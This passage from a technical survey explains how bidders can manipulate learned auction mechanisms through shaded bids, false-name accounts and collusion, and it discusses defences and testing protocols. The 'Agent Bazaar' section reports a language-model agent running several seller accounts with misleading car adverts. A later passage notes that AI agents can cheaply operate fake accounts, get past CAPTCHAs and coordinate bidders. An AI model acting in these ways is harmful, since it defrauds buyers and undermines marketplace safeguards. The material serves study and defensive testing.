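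$$\int_{1/2}^{1} v\cdot\tfrac12\,dv=\frac3{16}.$$

This is 2.25 times what she earns by telling the truth. Nedelec and colleagues, who give this example, also consider less extreme scaling. For any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, Ann's gain is $\frac{3}{16}-\frac{\alpha}{48}-\frac{\alpha^2}{12}$ and the seller's revenue is $\frac14+\frac{\alpha}{8}+\frac{\alpha^2}{24}$.

| Ann multiplies her values by | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Seller's revenue |
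|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (truthful) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.367 |
| 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.323 |
| Almost 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

Bob gains although he never lies, because Ann stops pushing up his price. The seller would earn 0.333 from a second-price auction with no reserve, so once Ann's multiplier drops below about 0.56, the seller would earn more by running that auction than by learning.

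Ann has to keep scaling her bids because the seller keeps retraining. She gains less if the seller first collects bids in second-price auctions with no reserve, where a truthful bidder earns 1/6 on average and a bidder near zero earns nothing. Bidding near zero then beats truthful bidding only if these auctions make up less than 5/13 of the total (about 38%). Milder scaling beats truthful bidding however long the learning lasts, because a slightly low bid loses only items for which Ann would have paid nearly their full value to her. If the seller uses half of all auctions for learning, her best multiplier is 0.625, and she earns 14% more than by bidding truthfully.

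Bidders can still steer the reserve when the seller sets the same one for everybody. *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2021) studies a seller who sets a common reserve from all recent bids. Ann bids 0.378 whenever her value is between 0.378 and 0.667, and bids truthfully otherwise. The reserve settles at 0.378, and Ann's gain rises from 0.083 to 0.109. Revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.383, so the seller loses about 40% of the revenue the reserve had added.

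They also explain why such a lie nearly always exists. Ann can lower the reserve by a small amount $\varepsilon$ by misreporting only when her value is close to the reserve. This happens with probability roughly $\varepsilon$, and she then loses at most roughly $\varepsilon$, so the lie costs her about $\varepsilon^2$. The lower reserve saves her about $\varepsilon$ in many other auctions.

### An attack that needs no knowledge of the seller's algorithm

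In the example above, Ann could work out her best lie because she knew the seller used Myerson's formula. Nobody has a formula for what RegretNet will learn from a given set of bids. Nedelec and colleagues therefore built an attack that uses only the profit each way of bidding earns after the seller retrains.

1. Start from truthful bidding, with a multiplier of 1 for each item.
2. Draw several sets of multipliers at random from a normal distribution centred on the current average, $\mu$.
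3. For each set, scale the attacker's bids and let the seller train her auction on them. The other bidders stay truthful.
4. Run the trained auction on fresh values, with the attacker still scaling her bids, and measure her profit using her true values.
5. Move $\mu$ towards the multipliers that earned more.
6. Repeat from step 2. The spread of the draws never shrinks, so the attack can adapt if the seller changes her method.

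With $L$ draws $\lambda_\ell$ that earn profits $U_\ell$, the update for one multiplier is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu+\rho\,\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}U_\ell\,\frac{\lambda_\ell-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the draws and $\rho$ is the step size. In the example of Ann and Bob, suppose $\mu$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the attack draws 0.7 and 0.9. These earn 0.132 and 0.101. The sum comes to −0.154, so with a step size of 0.5 the average multiplier falls to 0.72. Ann learns that lower bids pay without knowing why.

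Nedelec and colleagues ran 150 rounds of two-item auctions against RegretNet, with 12 draws per round, and retrained the seller's network every third round.

| Bidders | Values | Attacker's profit: truthful | Attacker's profit: scaled bids | Revenue: truthful | Revenue: scaled bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uniform | 0.149 | 0.306 | 0.882 | 0.696 |
| 3 | Uniform | 0.096 | 0.148 | 1.034 | 0.985 |
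| 2 | Exponential | 0.504 | 0.574 | 1.481 | 1.443 |
| 3 | Exponential | 0.249 | 0.294 | 1.804 | 1.801 |

With two bidders and uniform values, the attacker doubled her profit. Selling each item in a second-price auction without a reserve would have earned 0.666, and the attack removed 86% of RegretNet's extra revenue over that baseline. The attacker gained less in absolute terms with three bidders, because rival bids set the price more often and the learned part of the rule matters less. Even so, with three bidders and uniform values, the attacked network earned less than the 1.000 that plain second-price auctions would have earned.

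The three-bidder figures need some caution because the truthful network was probably undertrained. It earned 1.034, less than the roughly 1.06 that two separate Myerson auctions would earn with uniform values. Nedelec and colleagues also don't report the network's regret, so some of the attacker's profit may come from false bids that would have been profitable even if the seller had trained on honest data.

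In all of these experiments, only one bidder is strategic. If every bidder manipulates what the mechanism learns, the seller's data may not increase her revenue. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (Deng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that Myerson's auction then earns no more than simple formats that use no data, such as a first-price auction.

### Why this is not a zero-sum game

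A lower reserve can benefit both sides, as it did when Ann's past bids brought the painting's reserve below her value, so the game is not zero-sum.

A buyer can also gain without reducing the seller's revenue. Take a single buyer whose value is uniform on [0,1]. If she bids truthfully, the seller charges 1/2 and sells half the time, so on average the seller earns 1/4 and the buyer gains 1/8. Suppose she instead bids $\frac{1}{4(1-v)}$ when her value $v$ is below 1/2, and truthfully otherwise. She then bids 1/4 if her value is 0, and 0.417 if it is 0.4. Her bid now reaches a price $p$ between 1/4 and 1/2 with probability $\frac{1}{4p}$, so the seller earns $p\cdot\frac{1}{4p}=\frac14$ at every price in that range.

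If the seller breaks the tie by choosing the lowest price, she charges 1/4, always sells, and earns 1/4 as before. The buyer's average gain doubles to 1/4, even though the buyer sometimes pays more than the item is worth to her. A single buyer could do even better by bidding near zero, and the seller would then lose almost all her revenue. The buyer's profit is therefore a poor measure of the seller's loss.

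Nedelec and colleagues saw the same effect in single-item auctions run by MyersonNet. With two bidders, scaling gave the attacker 0.169 and the seller 0.304. A more flexible strategy, which reshaped low bids much as in the example above, was better for both, giving the attacker 0.181 and the seller 0.368. The seller still earned less than the 0.417 she would have got from truthful bids.

### Defences and what each one assumes

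**Pricing each bidder from the others' bids.** If a bidder's reserve price depends only on her rivals' past bids, she can't lower it by bidding less. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that truthful bidding is then an equilibrium, even for bidders who care about future auctions as much as the current one. The proof requires the seller to offer the item only to the highest bidder, and to keep it if that bidder bids below her reserve.

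Selling to a lower bidder who has met his own reserve would give bidders a reason to overbid, even though not selling to him looks wasteful. With uniform values, Ann could bid 1 whenever her value is above 1/2. Bob's reserve would rise to 1 and shut him out, so Ann would always buy at 1/2. Her average gain would increase from 1/12 to 1/8.

The defence also assumes that bidders resemble one another. If Ann's values are uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.1, the seller loses only 0.5% of the best possible revenue. If the shift is 0.3, she loses 3.9%. Nedelec and colleagues object that reserves matter most when one bidder values the items far more than anyone else, and that the seller then can learn nothing from the others' bids about what that bidder would pay.

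Deng, Guan and colleagues allow bidders to differ in any way. Each bidder reports a distribution of values and pays an entry fee that depends only on the other bidders' reports. This generality weakens the guarantee. For two bidders, one version guarantees the smaller of twice the revenue of a second-price auction and 1/48 of the value created if the item always went to whoever valued it most. They prove that no mechanism of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

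A seller can also reduce each bid's effect by setting one price from many people's bids. Suppose ten bidders bid 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 dollars, and the seller picks the price that would have earned the most. Prices of 5 and 6 dollars both earn 30 dollars, and she chooses the lower. If the top bidder had bid 3.58 dollars instead of 10, the price that earned the most would have been 3.58 dollars, which is 28% lower. With a hundred bidders at each amount, one false bid could lower the price by only 0.2%. But someone who placed all hundred of the 10-dollar bids could still lower it by 28% by bidding 3.58 dollars each time instead.

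Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, measure this as the largest fraction by which a bidder who controls $m$ of $N$ bids can lower the learned price. They prove that if high values become rare at least as quickly as in an exponential distribution, this fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to $m\log^3 N/\sqrt N$. The proof requires $m$ to be small compared with $\sqrt N$. On the shopping site from the threat model, each of the three advertisers places a third of the bids, so pooling would protect the site very little.

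**Limiting each bid's influence.** Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation so that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. Huang and colleagues use its techniques to limit how much one bid can move later prices. They also occasionally post a random price, so that a bidder whose bid is far from her true value risks missing a good purchase or making a bad one.

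Standard privacy isn't enough in repeated auctions, because Ann's bid affects the next price, which affects how a strategic Bob bids, which affects the price after that. Huang and colleagues therefore need a slightly stronger guarantee, and they assume that bidders cannot see the results of auctions they did not enter.

Reusche and Della Penna tried the idea on RegretNet in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021). They trained a network on a single set of bids from five bidders for three items, then used it to sell to the same bidders. During training, they capped the size of the regret gradient, which is used to adjust the network to reduce regret, and added noise to it. They retrained the network for every lie they tested, so their measure includes how the lie affects training.

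| | No noise | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest revenue | 1.99 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.19 |
| Largest gain from lying | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Moderate noise more than halved the gain, but further noise mostly reduced revenue. Reusche and Della Penna call the results preliminary, and another of their tables shows a gain of at most 0.033 at the 0.05 noise level. Their method also adds noise only to the part of each training step that lowers regret. The bids still reach the network unprotected through the part that raises revenue, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the finished auction.

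Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if bidders care noticeably less about future gains than present ones, or if no bidder takes part in a large share of the auctions. Some such condition is necessary, because earlier work showed that no pricing algorithm can guarantee good revenue against a perfectly patient buyer who comes every day.

Huh and Kandasamy's 2025 method, the Sparse Update Mechanism, also assumes impatience. The seller secretly chooses which rounds to learn from and sometimes posts a random price. Their guarantee covers every equilibrium among the buyers, not just a favourable one. Over $T$ rounds, with random prices in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, the seller's shortfall against the best fixed pricing rule is at most a constant times

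$$\Big(\varepsilon^{-1}+\varepsilon^{-5/2}\sqrt{\tfrac{\bar\gamma}{1-\bar\gamma}}\Big)\sqrt{T\log(T/\varepsilon)}+\varepsilon T,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the most that any buyer values a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now.

That limit is useful only if buyers are very impatient from one round to the next. Suppose a seller makes 10,000 sales a day and a buyer discounts the future by 10% a year. Then $\bar\gamma$ per sale is almost exactly 1, and the square root containing it is about 5,900. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the limit on the seller's loss is about 4,000 times the most the seller could earn in a year, even without the unstated constant. Actual losses may be smaller than the limit, but a tester would have to show that by experiment.

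**Tolerating corrupted data.** A little bad data can ruin an ordinary learning algorithm. Suppose a buyer's values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 dollar. The best price is 1 dollar, which earns 37 cents per buyer on average. If someone replaces the lowest 1% of past bids with bids of 100 dollars, a price of 100 dollars appears to earn an average of 1 dollar per buyer, because 1% of the recorded bids meet it. The seller switches to that price and sells essentially nothing. *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions* (Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis, 2021) gives a general form of this example. It also proposes a remedy, which is to find the most pessimistic well-behaved distribution that could have produced the data and run Myerson's auction for that distribution.

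The seller must know a limit on how far the corruption can shift the distribution. For the broader class of distributions, the guaranteed revenue is a fraction $1-5\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the optimum, where $\alpha$ is the total corruption over all bidders. This is half the optimum at 1% corruption and zero at 4%. If the seller sets Ann's price from her own bids, she can corrupt all of them, so the guarantee gives no protection against the attack in the two-bidder example.

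Some sellers learn what prices to set from facts about the buyer, such as the mileage a driver reports to an insurer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a seller who trusts these answers keeps losing revenue on every sale, however much data she collects. *SALE* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026) separates facts the seller can check from those she can't. While learning, the seller sets prices without using the unverified answers, so buyers have no reason to lie. Afterwards, she uses the answers but corrects for the lies she expects.

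In a simple version, a premium rises by 5 cents per reported mile, and understating by $d$ miles costs a driver $d^2/40{,}000$ dollars in effort and risk. Every driver then understates by 1,000 miles, which lowers their premium by 50 dollars, so the insurer can add 50 dollars to everyone's premium. To set this correction, the insurer must know what lying costs drivers. If that cost falls, drivers will understate by more and the same premium will be too low.

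### Testing the whole retraining loop

None of these defences clearly fits the shopping site, so it needs to test its own loop. Repeating Nedelec and colleagues' search in full could take a long time. If each network took nine hours to train, as RegretNet did for two bidders and three items, training a new one for each of the search's 1,800 draws would take almost two years on one machine. The protocol below starts with checks that need less computation.

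1. Copy the whole loop, including the rules for which bids enter the training data and whether each Sunday's training starts from the previous week's network. Past bids may not be enough to simulate it. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) points out that a past reserve hides the values below it, because those bidders submit nothing. The site may need a short period with low or random reserves to find out what they would have bid.
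2. Run the loop for several simulated weeks with truthful bidders, and repeat it with different random seeds. The variation in each advertiser's profit shows how large a gain has to be before it counts as evidence of an exploit.
3. Try a few fixed multipliers, such as 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and retrain after each. In the example of Ann and Bob, a multiplier of 0.5 alone reveals 70% of the gain available from scaling.
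4. Start the black-box search from the best of these. Let the attacker use a different multiplier for the banner and the sidebar, reshape low bids, overbid, or stay out. Also let it bid low before each retraining and truthfully afterwards, which Nedelec and colleagues' attacker could not do.
5. Add up the attacker's profit over all the weeks, including what it loses while steering the training. Calculate this first for a perfectly patient attacker, then for one that wants its money back within a month.
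6. Run the same false bids against a network trained on truthful data. Any gain that remains is ordinary regret within a single auction, and the rest comes from steering the training.
7. Vary the attacker's share of the training data and the number of rivals. Record the largest fall in price that it can cause with 1%, 10% and a third of the bids. Then let several advertisers learn at the same time, since prices may keep moving when everyone is adapting to everyone else.
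8. Compare the seller's revenue under attack with that of a second-price auction without a reserve. Nedelec and colleagues suggest calling a learning algorithm robust if no attack of a given type lowers revenue by more than a chosen amount. The site should set a limit on the attacker's profit as well, because an attack can be profitable without reducing revenue. If the learned auction earns less than the simple one, the site should stop retraining on bids.
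9. Add a defence and repeat the search from the beginning, including overbidding. An attack tuned to the undefended loop could miss a weakness that the defence itself creates, as when Ann raised Bob's reserve to shut him out.

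## Testing for false identities and colluding bidders

Regret measures only what one bidder could gain by changing its own bid, so an auction with zero regret can still reward bidders who open second accounts or agree on their bids as a group. A tester has to search for these attacks separately.

### Paying less under two names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders state a value for each bundle they want, and the auction picks the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the loss she causes the other bidders, which is the total value they would have received without her minus the total value they receive with her. The auction is strategyproof as long as each bidder uses a single name.

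Suppose Ann values each of two items at 6 dollars and the pair at 12. Her only rival, Bob, wants only the pair and values it at 8. If Ann bids truthfully under one name, she wins both items and pays 8 dollars, the value Bob loses because she takes part.

Now suppose Ann opens a second account and bids 6 for one item under each name. The two bids total 12 and still beat Bob. Without the first account, the best allocation would give Bob the pair, worth 8 to him. With it, the only other winner is the second account, which receives an item worth 6. The first account therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2 dollars, and so does the second. Ann pays 4 dollars in all instead of 8, because when the auction charges one of her accounts, it counts the other account's value as a benefit to somebody else.

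*The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) analyses this attack, using an example in which a second name cuts the price from 12 to 10. Ann can save more by exaggerating. If each account bids $b$ dollars, up to 8, it pays $8-b$, so two bids of 8 win both items for nothing. This is risky if she doesn't know Bob's value. If it were 15, her bids would still win, but she would pay 14 dollars for items worth 12 to her.

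False names can also let a bidder win items that another bidder values more. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one bidder values a pair of items at 100 dollars and another values it at 80. The second bidder loses if she bids under one name, but if she bids 80 for one item under each of two names, she wins both and pays 20 for each, or 40 in total.

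A second name can backfire, though. Suppose Bob wants only one item and would pay 5 dollars for either. Ann then pays 5 under one name but 10 under two, because each account pays for keeping an item from him. Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is safe from false names if, for every group of bidders, extra items add less value the more items the group already has to share. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that this condition often fails in practice, because sellers tend to choose bundle auctions when items are worth more together.

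### Why collusion needs its own test

An auction can be safe from false names and still be easy for colluders to exploit. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two items and two bidders, who have different favourites. Each bidder values her favourite at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. In a VCG auction, each wins her favourite and pays 8. Neither can gain by using a second name. But if both claim to want only their favourite, each pays nothing and gains 10 instead of 2.

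A mechanism can also be vulnerable to false identities but not to collusion. Suppose a seller sets a price and picks the buyer at random from everyone who bids above it. One person with five accounts has five chances to win, but several real people gain nothing by coordinating if each must benefit individually and keep whatever she wins.

That last condition matters because, if the winner can hand the item over, people who value it at less than the price can enter to raise a friend's chances. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) therefore treats colluders as a single bidder that can move both items and money among its members. A tester should adopt this stronger assumption unless the platform can prevent such transfers.

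### Searching over several bids at once

The search for single false bids extends to both attacks. For a bidder $i$ with up to $K$ accounts, whose value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i^{(K)}(v)=\max_{k\le K}\;\max_{b^1,\dots,b^k}\Big[\sum_j v_{ij}\sum_{h=1}^{k}z_{hj}-\sum_{h=1}^{k}p_h-c\,(k-1)\Big]-u_i(v_i;v).$$

Here $z_{hj}$ is account $h$'s chance of winning item $j$, $p_h$ is its payment, and $c$ is the cost of each extra account. For a coalition $C$ whose members can pass items to one another, it is

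$$\mathrm{rgt}_C(v)=\max_{b_C}\Big[\sum_j\big(\max_{i\in C}v_{ij}\big)\sum_{i\in C}z_{ij}-\sum_{i\in C}p_i\Big]-\sum_{i\in C}u_i(v_i;v).$$

Each item counts at the highest value any member places on it. If members must keep what they win, the term in brackets becomes the sum of their individual utilities. Apart from the cost $c$, a false account is a coalition partner whose true values are all zero, so one program can run both searches.

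The space of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of items, accounts and bidders. With ten items, a single bidder chooses ten numbers and a bidder with three accounts chooses 30. If the flaw in the earlier ten-item example appeared only when two accounts both bid low on everything, the share of random starts in the right region would fall from one in 170,000 to one in 29 billion. In auctions where bidders name a price for every bundle, each account submits 1,023 numbers for ten items. The tester also has to choose which bidders collude. Five bidders can form 26 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013.

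Good starting points therefore matter even more than in the single-bidder search. For false names, the tester can start by giving each account the truthful bid for one item, or by combining the best single-account lie with extra accounts that bid zero. Zero bids deserve a separate test because a badly trained RegretNet may give them a small chance of winning for free, since it charges a fraction of the reported value.

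Kudva and colleagues prove that in a VCG auction of identical items where each bidder wants one, colluders do best when each bids either her true value or zero. Five colluders therefore have only 32 combinations to try. Suppose there are two items and the bidders' values are 10, 9, 8 and 3. Both winners pay the third-highest bid, which is 8. If the bidder with value 8 colludes with the one with value 10 and bids zero, the price falls to 3. Trained auctions may have other weaknesses, but these combinations add little computation to a test.

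The search should also allow an attacker to abandon an account. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, a bidder wants only item B, worth 20 dollars to her, in a VCG auction where one rival offers 100 for A and B together and another offers 40 for A. She bids 100 for A under one name and 60 for B under another. The auction charges 40 for A and nothing for B. She then abandons the first account without paying and keeps B for free. A platform that bills winners after the auction is open to this attack, and the formulas above don't capture it because they include the payment for every account.

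### Training a network to resist false names

Sakurai, Oyama and colleagues (2019), in *Deep False-Name-Proof Auction Mechanisms*, added false names to RegretNet's training. Their loss has the original terms for revenue and ordinary regret, plus two more of the same form:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i'\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}{}_i^{\,\mathrm{fn}}+\frac{\rho'}{2}\Big(\sum_i\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}{}_i^{\,\mathrm{fn}}\Big)^2,$$

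where $\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}{}_i^{\,\mathrm{fn}}$ is the largest gain from false names that the training search has found for bidder $i$.

A neural network accepts a fixed number of bids, so one built for three bidders can't take a bid from a fourth account. Sakurai and colleagues therefore left out one of the three bidders and gave the empty place to another bidder's second account. There are three possible pairs of real bidders, and either member of a pair can be the attacker, which makes six cases. These cases cover an attacker facing one rival but never two. Testing an attacker against two rivals requires training the network with spare places.

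Their experiments had two items and three bidders, each of whom wanted either a single item or only the pair. For every set of values, training used 100 random ordinary lies and 100 random false-name bids. In one experiment, bidders had only seven possible sets of values, including 8.4 or 10 for the pair. The table compares the trained network with three hand-designed auctions when a bidder values the pair at 10 and her rival values it at 8.4. She bids 5 for each item when she uses two names.

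| Auction | Price under one name | Outcome under two names | Gain under one name | Gain under two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 8.40 | Wins both for 6.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| Adaptive Reserve Price | 8.40 | Wins both for 8.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Minimal Bundle | 8.40 | Wins nothing | 1.60 | 0 |
| Trained network | 8.63 | Pays 7.48 for a 79.6% chance of both | 1.37 | 0.48 |

Sakurai and colleagues calculate the last gain as −0.65 because they multiply the two accounts' chances of winning (0.858 and 0.796) as if the auction drew them independently. But the network gives the rival the pair with probability 0.142, which is 1 − 0.858, so the account with the 0.858 chance wins its item whenever the rival doesn't win, including every time the other account wins. The attacker therefore gets both items 79.6% of the time, and her gain is 0.48. This attack still isn't worthwhile, but the same shortcut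 could cause a tester to miss one that is. A tester should calculate these chances from the auction's actual draws.

They report checking every possible false-name bid in this experiment and finding none that was profitable, though the check is reliable only if the formula behind it is correct. The evidence is weaker for their other experiment, in which values came from continuous ranges. For that one, they show the network's output for three sets of bids and say that it resists false names, but give no regret figure. Its revenue averaged 0.755, out of 1.021 in value created. They did not train a comparison network without the extra penalty, so the revenue cost of this protection is unknown.

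### Defences and their costs

The simplest false-name-proof rule sells all the items as one lot in a second-price auction. Extra accounts can then only raise the winner's price. But if ten people each want a different item and value it at 10 dollars, one of them gets everything, and the sale creates 10 dollars of value instead of 100. The Minimal Bundle rule reduces this waste by giving each winner only the items she wants. Even so, if two honest people each value a different item at 6 dollars, the rule gives both items to a rival who values the pair at 8, because the two people could be one person with two accounts.

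No rule avoids this problem completely. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give them to the people who value them most. Suppose one did:

1. Two people each bid 7 for a different item, and Carol bids 8 for the pair. The two win, since 14 is more than 8. Either would still have won with a bid just above 1, so neither can pay more than about 1.
2. Someone who values both items at 7 each could pose as those two people and pay about 2. To remove her reason to do so, the auction must charge her no more than that under one name.
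3. Someone who values the items at only 3 each can now claim to value them at 7. She pays about 2 for items worth 6 to her, although Carol values them at 8.

Checking everyone's identity stops false names but may put honest users off. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking only some identities. If a set of bids could come from one person profiting from several accounts, the auction must check at least two of those accounts. In the example of Ann and Bob, it would require proof of identity for both of Ann's accounts. She can provide it for only one, so the auction removes the other, and her remaining bid of 6 loses to Bob's 8. Most losing bids need no check. However, colluders who are real people would all pass the checks.

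An entry fee of 4 dollars per account would not reliably stop Ann, who saves 4 dollars by splitting her truthful bid and up to 8 by exaggerating. If her two accounts belonged to two honest people, each would gain 4 dollars, and the fee would wipe out that gain. A one-off fee is even less effective when auctions repeat, because even tiny gains per auction soon add up to cover it.

**Relying on attackers' caution.** Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*, study attackers who know nothing about rival bids and judge each option by its worst result. Such attackers won't exaggerate, because they might overpay, so VCG still gives the items to the people who value them most. The theorem doesn't cover revenue, and its assumption suits a one-off sale better than the shopping site, where attackers can learn by trial and error.

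**Using information about who colludes.** Kudva and colleagues assume that the seller has a classifier, trained on past auctions or facts such as firm size, that labels each bidder as honest or colluding. Their auction sells identical items to bidders who each want one. It goes through the bids labelled honest from the lowest upwards and sets a price at least as high as every bid it has checked. Anyone who bid more than the price can buy, but bidders labelled honest go first. For example, if the honest bids are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, the auction might check the lowest three and set a price of 6.50. The bidders at 7 and 9 buy, and suspected colluders who bid more than 6.50 can buy any remaining items at that price.

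If the classifier makes no mistakes, neither individual bidders nor the colluders as a group can gain by lying. If it makes mistakes, honest bidders still have no reason to lie, and missing a colluder does less harm than mislabelling an honest bidder. In simulations with ten items and 110 bidders, 90% of them colluding, VCG's revenue fell to 49% of its collusion-free level for uniform values and 39% for exponential ones. The new auction with a perfect classifier kept at least 93% for uniform values and at least 80% for exponential ones.

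The mechanism did fairly well even when a coin toss replaced the classifier. Kudva and colleagues measured revenue, total value created and value to honest bidders as percentages of their levels in a collusion-free VCG auction, for every share of colluders from 10% to 90%. The lowest figure was 80% for uniformly distributed values and 57% for exponentially distributed ones, compared with 49% and 39% for VCG with colluders.

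These simulations treat all colluders as one group. If two rival groups competed for the leftover items, each could enter extra bids to improve its chances, as in the fixed-price lottery. The simulated colluders also never changed their behaviour to fool the classifier, though real ones probably would. The method does not yet cover auctions of different items, such as the shopping site's banner and sidebar.

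### One agent with many seller accounts

False identities are also useful outside auctions, particularly in markets that rely on ratings. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all run by language models. One dishonest agent controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the seller accounts. It advertised cars in poor condition as being in better condition, and wrote each account's adverts in a different style.

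In each of 50 rounds, a buyer saw up to five random adverts and could buy one car. Buyers then rated the seller on whether the car matched its description. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When an account's reputation fell below 0.3, the dishonest agent replaced the account with a new one, whose reputation started at 0.8.

Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers, with three runs per setting. When buyers could see reputations, the dishonest agent took less than 5% of sales revenue with three accounts and 10–17% with nine, even though nine accounts made up three-quarters of all sellers. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less, with offers falling from about ten per round to six. Some of that fall may reflect a shortage of cars from honest sellers, because each false account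 replaced an honest seller. In a real market, false accounts would usually be added without removing honest sellers.

Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations while the false accounts' fell to 0.4–0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues then told Gemini buyers to compare each car's price with its claimed condition and the seller's reputation. When there were six false accounts, this instruction cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

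They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to be a more careful buyer. Its detection rate for false accounts rose from 88% to 92%, even as the number of false accounts grew from three to about seven. It still bought from them 11% of the time.

The dishonest agent followed a fixed plan and never learned from what buyers did, so these figures don't show how much an adaptive fraudster could take. A tester should also vary the reputation rule. Because a new account starts with a reputation score of 0.8, the agent can escape a bad record by opening another account. A lower starting score would make this less profitable, but would also make it harder for honest newcomers to sell anything.

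### Why cheap AI agents make this worse

Running nine convincing seller accounts used to take a lot of work, because someone had to write the adverts, answer messages and keep each seller's story consistent. An AI agent can now do this cheaply, and it can also get past some of the usual obstacles. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, work only if software can't easily solve them.

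Filters that look for similar text may not help much either. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had language-model agents write reports from the same evidence and combined them as if they were independent. As the number of reports from one source rose from 1 to 32, the combined estimate's stated range went from containing the true answer in 94% of cases to 26%. A filter meant to group reports by source responded mainly to their wording. Changing how the reports were written changed its average count of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the true number of sources changed it by 0.04.

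False identities can be profitable even in large markets. Some mechanisms are nearly strategyproof when there are many participants, because each participant has little influence on prices. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) shows that, in one such exchange, this protection only covers individual accounts. A person who controls a fixed share of the accounts as the market grows keeps her influence and can still profit from lying. Similarly, a seller may set each bidder's reserve price from other bidders' past bids so that bidders can't influence their own reserves, but this fails if some of those bids come from the bidder's own accounts.

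An AI agent can also make several participants act as one. If all three advertisers on the shopping site hired the same bidding agent, it could maximise their joint profit without any of them contacting a rival. The coalition search should therefore include every group of bidders who use the same software, even if they have no other connection.

The number of accounts in the test should depend on what an account costs, not on how many a person could manage by hand. The tester can keep adding accounts to the search until one more would earn less than it costs. If the network reaches its maximum number of bidders first, the test has not found the limit of the attack, and the site's operator needs to know what the live system does when one more account tries to bid.

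## Training simulated agents to find loopholes in tax and market rules

An attack can also stretch over many auctions, so that no single bid looks profitable. In one attack from the shopping site's threat model, an advertiser uses up a rival's daily budget and then buys cheaply. Suppose the site sells one slot to each of 100 visitors in a second-price auction. A slot is worth 1 dollar to Bob, 50 cents to Ann and 10 cents to Carol, and Bob can spend 40 dollars a day. If everyone bids truthfully, Bob wins the first 80 slots at 50 cents each and runs out of money. Ann then wins the last 20 at 10 cents each and gains 8 dollars.

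If Ann bids 99 cents instead, Bob pays 99 cents a slot and can afford only 40. Ann wins the other 60 at Carol's price and gains 24 dollars, which triples her profit for the day. Regret is still zero in every auction, because her false bid earns nothing extra in any one of them. She loses the first 40 whether she bids 50 cents or 99, and a truthful bid would win the last 60 at the same price.

To find attacks like this, a tester builds a simulator of the whole day, holds the rule fixed and trains agents to earn as much as they can under it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts by trying actions more or less at random and gradually favours those that earned more. The tester then compares the agents' profit with that of truthful participants and examines the agents' actions to find the source of the difference. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026)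 applies this kind of training to power auctions, where each simulated generator sees its own output, its profit and the prices across the network before it bids again.

### The AI Economist

In the best-known example, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to set income tax rates in a simulated economy whose taxpayers were also learning. In a revised version (2021), they trained it for longer and added more taxpayers.

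In the main version, four agents live on a 25-by-25 grid. They collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and use one of each to build a house, which earns the builder 10 to 30 coins depending on skill. Each action costs effort. An agent's utility is

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,$$

where $C$ is its coins after tax and $L$ is its total effort. The number $\eta$, set at 0.23, makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before. The least skilled agents learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed those roles.

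A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, a network called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and shares it equally among the agents. The planner's inputs include the agents' incomes and possessions but not their skills, and its reward is social welfare. One measure of welfare is the total number of coins earned, multiplied by an equality score that runs from 0 (one agent has everything) to 1 (all have the same).

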